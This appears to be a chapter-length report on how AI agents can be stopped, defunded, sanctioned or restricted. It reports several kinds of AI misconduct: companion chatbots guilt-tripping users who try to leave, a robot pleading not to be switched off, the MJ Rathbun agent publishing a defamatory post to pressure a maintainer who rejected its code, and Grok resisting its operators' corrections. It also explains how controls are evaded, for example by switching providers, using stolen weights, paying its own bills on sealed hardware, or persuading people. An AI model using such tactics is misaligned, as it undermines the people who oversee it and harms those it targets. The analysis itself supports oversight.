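The rules quickly reduced what companies offered. Science and Technology Daily's *Human-like AI Services Must Not Cross Red Lines* (2026) reports that two large platforms, Doubao and Qwen, announced an end to their custom agents on the day the rules took effect. Some users presumably lost harmless characters along with the manipulative ones. The law professor Xue Jun told Song and Wen, in *Rules on Human-like AI Take Effect* (2026), that compliance costs and uncertain risks were the main reason for the closures. People understand "emotion" differently, he said, so companies would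 rather close a feature than guess where the limit lies. He also said that private one-to-one conversations are especially hard to supervise.

The rules don't cover customer service and work assistants if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. The mug seller's agent would therefore be exempt, even if it sent the potter friendly emails about his glazes for eight weeks.

### American companion-chatbot laws

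American states have also started by regulating companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York requires operators to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service.

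Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further for minors. It prohibits chatbots from producing output designed to discourage minors from taking breaks and from simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave. Science and Technology Daily's *Chatbots Are Quietly Influencing Human Choices* (2026) describes research in which chatbots used guilt and the fear of missing out to keep users from ending a conversation. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found manipulative replies to roughly two in five of the goodbyes they examined on popular companion apps.

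A ban on chatbots trying to stop users from leaving is fairly easy to enforce because a goodbye is easy to recognise. An inspector can open test accounts, say goodbye a thousand times and count the replies that try to keep the user there. The ban still needs exceptions, since a chatbot should be able to urge a suicidal user to stay and call for help. American courts have not settled how far constitutional free speech protection covers a chatbot's output, so companies may challenge broader bans.

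### Robots that asked to stay on

Attachment matters for control because people may hesitate to switch off a machine they care about. In a 2018 experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues, people did tasks with a small humanoid robot called Nao, and the researchers then asked them to switch it off. About half of them heard the robot object, "No! Please do not switch me off!" Of these 43 people, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no objection.

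People hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike rather than friendly before it objected, perhaps because the plea surprised them more. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its wishes. In a 2007 experiment, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that people took almost three times as long to switch off a begging robot if it had been clever and agreeable during a game.

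Leaving these robots on harmed nobody, so the experiments probably overstate how often people would refuse to switch one off in an emergency. But when an agent acts fast, even a short delay can be harmful. An agent can also plead without knowing anyone's secrets, which it needed for the blackmail in the experiments described earlier.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Attachment can also make it harder for a company to withdraw a model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but with so many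 people using ChatGPT, that was still a very large number.

OpenAI could always switch GPT-4o off, but users changed the company's decision. Attachment wasn't their only reason, since some preferred the model's writing or had built their work around it. The case also doesn't show that the model was trying to survive, because training a model to please people may be enough to make some of them defend it. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and it blamed the flattery partly on training on users' ratings.

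Bringing back GPT-4o was a commercial choice, but similar pressure could delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model. A company can prepare by deciding what evidence would require a withdrawal and leaving the decision to people who don't depend on the model's popularity.

The mug seller can take similar precautions. She could give her hosting login to a friend who never talks to the agent, along with permission to switch the server off. She could also set the server to shut down at the end of each month unless she renews it, so that the agent goes off if she hesitates.

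## When does one form of control work while another fails?

All five forms of control work on the mug seller's agent. She can switch it off, stop paying for it, and limit what it does and whom it writes to, and a court can hold her responsible for it. If the same agent ran on a stranger's home computer, some of these controls would fail and others would still work. Controls fail for four common reasons, and the reason determines which ones fail.

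| Kind of failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The means exist, but nobody has the authority | A hosting company could shut down an agent that is flooding a potter with orders, but nobody can require it to | A legal power to order the stop |
| The authority exists, but the means do not | A court orders an agent to stop, and nobody can find the computer it runs on | Off-switches and owner registration, in place before the agent starts work |
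| Control lies with the wrong party | Only the agent's owner can stop it, and she profits from what it does | A second person or an agency that can also stop it |
| Control is too costly to use | A hospital could switch off its ordering agent, but would run out of medicines | A way to manage without the agent |

A remedy for one of these failures often does nothing for another. A judge's power to stop an agent is useless if nobody can find the machine it runs on. Improving the off-switch doesn't help if the only person who can press it likes what the agent is doing. Perez adds that even at a single stopping point, the permissions needed to keep an agent stopped may belong to different parties. For example, the mug seller might be able to end her program while only the contractor who built it can cancel its automatic restart.

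### A study of 1,213 incidents

Perez tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, and what is missing when nobody does. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his questions and excluded another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

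Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the same reports about each incident and classified it independently. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. If the system could have been stopped but wasn't, the final classification also recorded whether legal authority or technology was missing. Perez settled many of the hard cases himself and the rest using rules he had registered before applying them to the whole set.

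Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Counting the disputed cases as unstopped raises the figure to about 86%. In the remaining 241 incidents, an institution usually stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
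| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in time | 32 |

In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The built-in cutoff, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", accounted for only 13% of the stops.

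What counts as a stop is debatable, so the 80% figure depends partly on fine judgments. Perez did not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. The study records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. It does record a stop for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a test car had killed a pedestrian, though the two cases look rather similar.

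### Missing authority or missing technology?

Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents where no stop was used. In 340 of them, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, no stop was available, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in 126.

His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it, so courts went on using it. His example of missing technology is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and nothing else in the car could recognise the danger in time.

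For agentic systems the balance reverses, and technology is usually the missing element.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Possible stop absent for lack of authority | Possible stop absent for lack of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The type of harm made a similar difference. Authority was the missing element in 92% of economic harm cases, 90% of societal harm cases and 83% of informational harm cases, but in only 20% of physical harm cases.

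These figures are weak evidence that agents like the mug seller's mainly need better off-switches. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. A car has to recognise a hazard and brake within seconds. An email agent can also do a lot of harm in seconds, but someone can stop it with existing technology by revoking a password.

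Agentic systems lacked the technology most often, yet they were also the most likely to be stopped. Both can be true because a regulator can take a fleet of cars off the road after a crash that nothing inside the car could have prevented. California did something similar in 2021, when it suspended Pony.ai's permit to test cars without drivers. For the same type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

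Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting an attempt to stop it. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both cases can be explained without assuming that the system wanted to survive. The data end in May 2026, so they don't include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months later.

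### How reliable are the classifications?

The finding that authority is usually missing depends heavily on one rule. Perez had the models classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority, because what was mainly missing was a legal duty to remove the content. But no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance, so these cases could also count as a lack of technology. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases classified as lacking authority. If those 249 had counted as a lack of technology instead, the share of cases lacking authority would have fallen from 80% to about 41%. The result for agentic systems would barely have changed, since only five agentic cases counted as a lack of authority.

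The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. They also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, which weakens the comparison by autonomy. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the answers for five.

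The database records failures that became public. If a company quietly stops a system before it does damage, there is usually nothing to report. The true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops is therefore probably lower than 80%, though nobody knows by how much.

In 273 of the 972 incidents, the models split on whether a stop was available but unused or possible but absent. Perez gives the example of an operator that could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to. The operator had a stop, but the wrong party had control, because a victim could neither use the stop nor make the operator use it.

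### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib as a volunteer. It is a free programming library for drawing charts and is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to be involved, as he explains in the first of four posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026).

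The agent searched the internet for information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. It later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Willison (2026) wrote on February 12 that it was still active in a number of them and that its owner might not be paying attention.

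At first nobody knew who owned the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, which anyone can install for free without giving a name. Shambaugh pointed out that no company could shut such agents down centrally, because they run on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and use a mixture of commercial and open models.

Six days after the attack, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" and described supervising it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

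The table shows who could have used each form of control at each stage. It is based on Shambaugh's account, and some entries are inferences.

| Stage | Stop | Defund | Sanction | Restrict | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code was rejected | Operator | Operator | Nobody, as it had done no known harm | Operator, GitHub and each project's maintainers | Operator, by reviewing posts |
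| When the attack appeared | Operator, who was not reviewing posts | Operator | Nobody who knew whom to pursue | Maintainers and GitHub | GitHub, which hosted the blog |
| While the owner was unknown | Operator | Operator; each model provider only in part | A court, if it could first identify the operator | Maintainers and GitHub | GitHub |
| After the operator came forward | Operator, whom Shambaugh could now ask | Operator | Still hard, because the operator stayed anonymous | Operator, maintainers and GitHub | Operator and GitHub |

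The limit on the agent's actions worked throughout, and the agent never got permission to change matplotlib. It tried to get around that limit by using the attack to pressure Shambaugh, who enforced it. This failed with him, but about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. Shambaugh doesn't think these readers were foolish, since checking every claim in such a post takes far more work than producing it.

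The operator had also set limits by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. Nothing similar protected the people the agent might write about. The agent's written instructions were to be decent and not to leak private information, but also not to "stand down" when it was right.

GitHub, the website where developers share code, could have acted without finding the operator, because it hosted both the agent's account and its blog. Suspending the account would have stopped the agent from posting there, but the program would have kept running and could have started a blog elsewhere. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent was no longer active on GitHub when he wrote his fourth post, but the program may still be running.

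The operator presumably paid for the models, so cutting off the agent's money would have been up to them. There is no sign that the agent had its own funds. But within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, somebody created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders probably created it. If the agent had held a share of the token, as Spore.fun's agents did with theirs, the publicity from its attack could have paid for its compute.

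### Did the agent act on its own?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that an operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's GitHub record supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. But the operator could have sent it messages during that time, and nobody has seen its full logs. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that prompting one to do it would also be trivial.

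Which control would have worked depends heavily on how autonomous the agent was. If the agent acted alone, a rule that a person must approve each post would probably have prevented the attack. If the operator wanted the attack, the operator would have approved it, and only someone else, such as GitHub, a model provider or a court, could have helped. Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to everyone else because harassment has become easy either way, and this is true for the victims.

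Shambaugh wants laws that let people trace an agent to its owner, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules. Tracing would have helped in both cases, because he could have contacted the operator on the first day instead of waiting for a message. It would not have let him stop the agent himself.

### Four versions of the shop agent

Suppose an agent that sells mugs starts sending customers false invoices. In the first version of this case, the agent uses a hosted model and has a known owner. In the second, it uses an open-weight model on a computer nobody has located, and its owner is unknown. In the third, it pays its own bills and keeps its keys in sealed hardware that its creator can't open. The fourth is the same as the first, except that a hospital also depends on the agent to order supplies.

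The ratings below are an analysis based on the evidence in the earlier sections. Nobody has measured them.

| Form of control | Hosted model, known owner | Open-weight model, unknown owner | Self-funding, sealed hardware | Hospital supplies depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Strong: the owner, the hosting company or the provider can act | Weak: only the owner can act until someone finds the machine | Medium: the server company can act, unless a copy runs elsewhere | Strong in technical terms, but costly |
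| Withdrawal of resources | Strong: each company can close an account | Weak: it needs little more than electricity | Weak to medium: issuers can freeze some tokens, and suppliers can refuse it | Strong, but as costly as a shutdown |
| Legal sanction | Medium to strong: depends on the owner's assets | Weak: there is nobody to sue | Weak: the creator may be known but can't hand over the money | Strong: the hospital and its supplier are easy to find and have assets |
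| Limits on action | Strong: the owner can set caps and remove keys | Medium: banks and websites can still refuse it | Medium: the services it uses can refuse it | Medium: a tight limit may block an urgent order |
| Limits on persuasion | Medium: the provider and the email company can filter or block messages | Weak: only the services that carry its messages can act | Weak: only the services that carry its messages can act | Medium: staff can learn what to check, but are used to trusting it |

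Every version has at least one row where control is not weak. Even when nobody can find the agent with the unknown owner, it still has to send invoices and collect the money, so an email company can block the sender and a bank can close the account that receives the payments. Neither company needs to know who owns the agent or which model it uses. But each protects only its own customers, so the agent can move on to other companies' customers, and every new service has to recognise it again.

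The agent on sealed hardware is easier to stop than the one with the unknown owner, if it hasn't copied itself, because its server company can end the service. But the sealed hardware may keep the company from knowing what the agent is doing, in which case the company would have to act on a complaint from outside. The customers who complain would not get their money back unless the agent returned it.

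Almost everyone can stop the hospital's agent, but few will want to, because stopping it could cause a shortage of medicines and kill patients. The invoices are only a nuisance to some customers. The hospital's best response may therefore be to take away the agent's access to email and leave its ordering tool running. This works only if someone has already given the two jobs separate permissions.

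### How long can a hospital manage without its agent?

The cost of a stop depends largely on decisions that people made before the emergency. Suppose the hospital uses 100 boxes of supplies a day and has 200 in stock. If staff ordering by telephone can bring in 60 boxes a day, the stock shrinks by 40 a day and lasts five days:

stock ÷ (daily use − daily supply without the agent) = 200 ÷ (100 − 60) = 5 days.

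| Preparation | Daily use | Daily supply without the agent | Time until stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 2 days |
| Staff can order by telephone | 100 | 60 | 5 days |
| More staff know how to order | 100 | 80 | 10 days |
| Telephone orders, with non-urgent treatment postponed | 70 | 60 | 20 days |

If repairing the agent takes a week, a hospital that has trained more staff can switch it off, but one with only a telephone and a few people who know how to use it can do so only by postponing some treatment. The last row corresponds to the minimum service that Perez would require, with separate rules setting the minimum for each sector. He also wants the supervising authority to have its own plan, so that it doesn't depend on the systems it may have to stop.

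Such supply failures also happen without AI. In early September 2026, according to Perez, a bloom of bacteria in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. A country in that position needs another source of water whether the cause is a bacterium, a storm or an AI agent, so it should probably spend some of the money needed to prepare for an AI shutdown anyway.

### Controls that fail together

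Several controls can fail at once when they all depend on one company. The provider of a hosted model can refuse the agent's requests, close its account, screen its actions and messages for danger, and tell a court who pays the bill. If someone steals the model's parameters and runs a copy, the provider can't use any of these controls on it. The copy keeps its original training, but whoever holds it can train it further to remove its refusals.

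Counting safeguards can be misleading. Suppose there are three, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same provider runs all three, and there is a 2% chance that someone has copied the model, which would defeat them all, they fail together at least 2% of the time, or at least twenty times as often as if they were independent.

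MJ Rathbun's operator avoided part of the providers' control without stealing anything, by switching between them. No single provider could see a pattern, and a refusal from one would not have stopped the agent for long. An operator who runs an open-weight model avoids provider control more completely, because the developer has given copies of the model away.

Safeguards from separate parties are less likely to fail together. In the shop, a spending cap at the payment company would still work if every safeguard at the model's provider failed. Using separate parties also makes it less likely that one mistake or one government order will stop everybody's agents, as happened with Fable and Mythos. But each party sees only part of what the agent does.

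### Controls that work against each other

Property makes an agent easier to punish but harder to defund. If an AI-run company such as the proposed A-corp holds $20,000, a court can take the money, and the threat of losing it may influence how the company's agents behave. But at $30 a day, that money would also keep the mug agent running for nearly two years with no income. An agent on sealed hardware has the worst combination, because it can spend its money on staying active and a court can't take that money away.

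One way to reduce this conflict is to separate the money a court can seize from the money the agent can spend. The law could require a deposit, held by a bank or insurer, that the agent cannot access. The deposit could compensate victims, but the agent could not spend it on servers. The threat of losing the deposit might not influence the agent, however, since an agent may not care about money it can never use.

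The threat of punishment can also make it harder to get an agent shut down. An operator who expects a lawsuit has a reason to stay hidden, and a hidden operator is hard to contact with a shutdown request. In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that he wasn't upset and that the operator could contact him anonymously. That may have helped bring the operator forward, although the public attention may have done so anyway. He gave up some of his chance of holding anyone responsible, and in return he got the agent's instructions and someone he could ask to shut it down.

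Silencing an agent can also destroy evidence. If GitHub had deleted MJ Rathbun's account on the first day, fewer people would have read the attack, but Shambaugh could not have built his record of the 59 hours. A platform can instead hide an account from the public and keep a copy of its contents for investigators.

Shutdown and limits on action, in contrast, support each other. The most an agent can lose is roughly its hourly spending limit multiplied by the hours until someone stops it. If the mug seller sleeps for eight hours and the agent can spend at most $20 an hour, she can lose up to $160. Without a limit, the agent could spend the whole $300 before she could reach the off-switch, even if she were awake. Halving the limit reduces the possible loss as much as halving the delay, and the limit is usually much easier to change than when a person wakes up.

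### Controls that need a human decision

Persuasion can weaken any control that depends on someone's decision. The owner has to decide to press the off-switch, a supporter has to decide not to send the agent money, a victim has to decide to sue, and a person reviewing the agent's requests has to be willing to say no. An agent that can talk to these people may be able to change their minds. Users' attachment to GPT-4o changed a company's decision, even though the model may not have tried to change it.

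Automatic controls are more resistant to persuasion. A daily spending cap, a key that expires at five o'clock and a chip licence that runs out all work without anyone having to decide at the time. But a person set each of these controls and can usually change it, so an agent that can contact that person can try to persuade them to do so.

If a server shuts down unless its owner renews it, the agent running on it stops when the owner hesitates. This default suits a mug shop better than a hospital, where one forgotten renewal could leave a ward without supplies.

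An agent can influence people without arguing for anything, because they often rely on it for the facts. Suppose the hospital's agent also writes the daily stock report and misses 100 boxes in a storeroom, so the report shows 100 boxes instead of 200. Staff can order 60 a day by telephone, so they believe the stock will last two and a half days rather than five. If the repair would take four days, they will wrongly decide that they can't switch the agent off without running out. The hospital can guard against this by having someone count the boxes.
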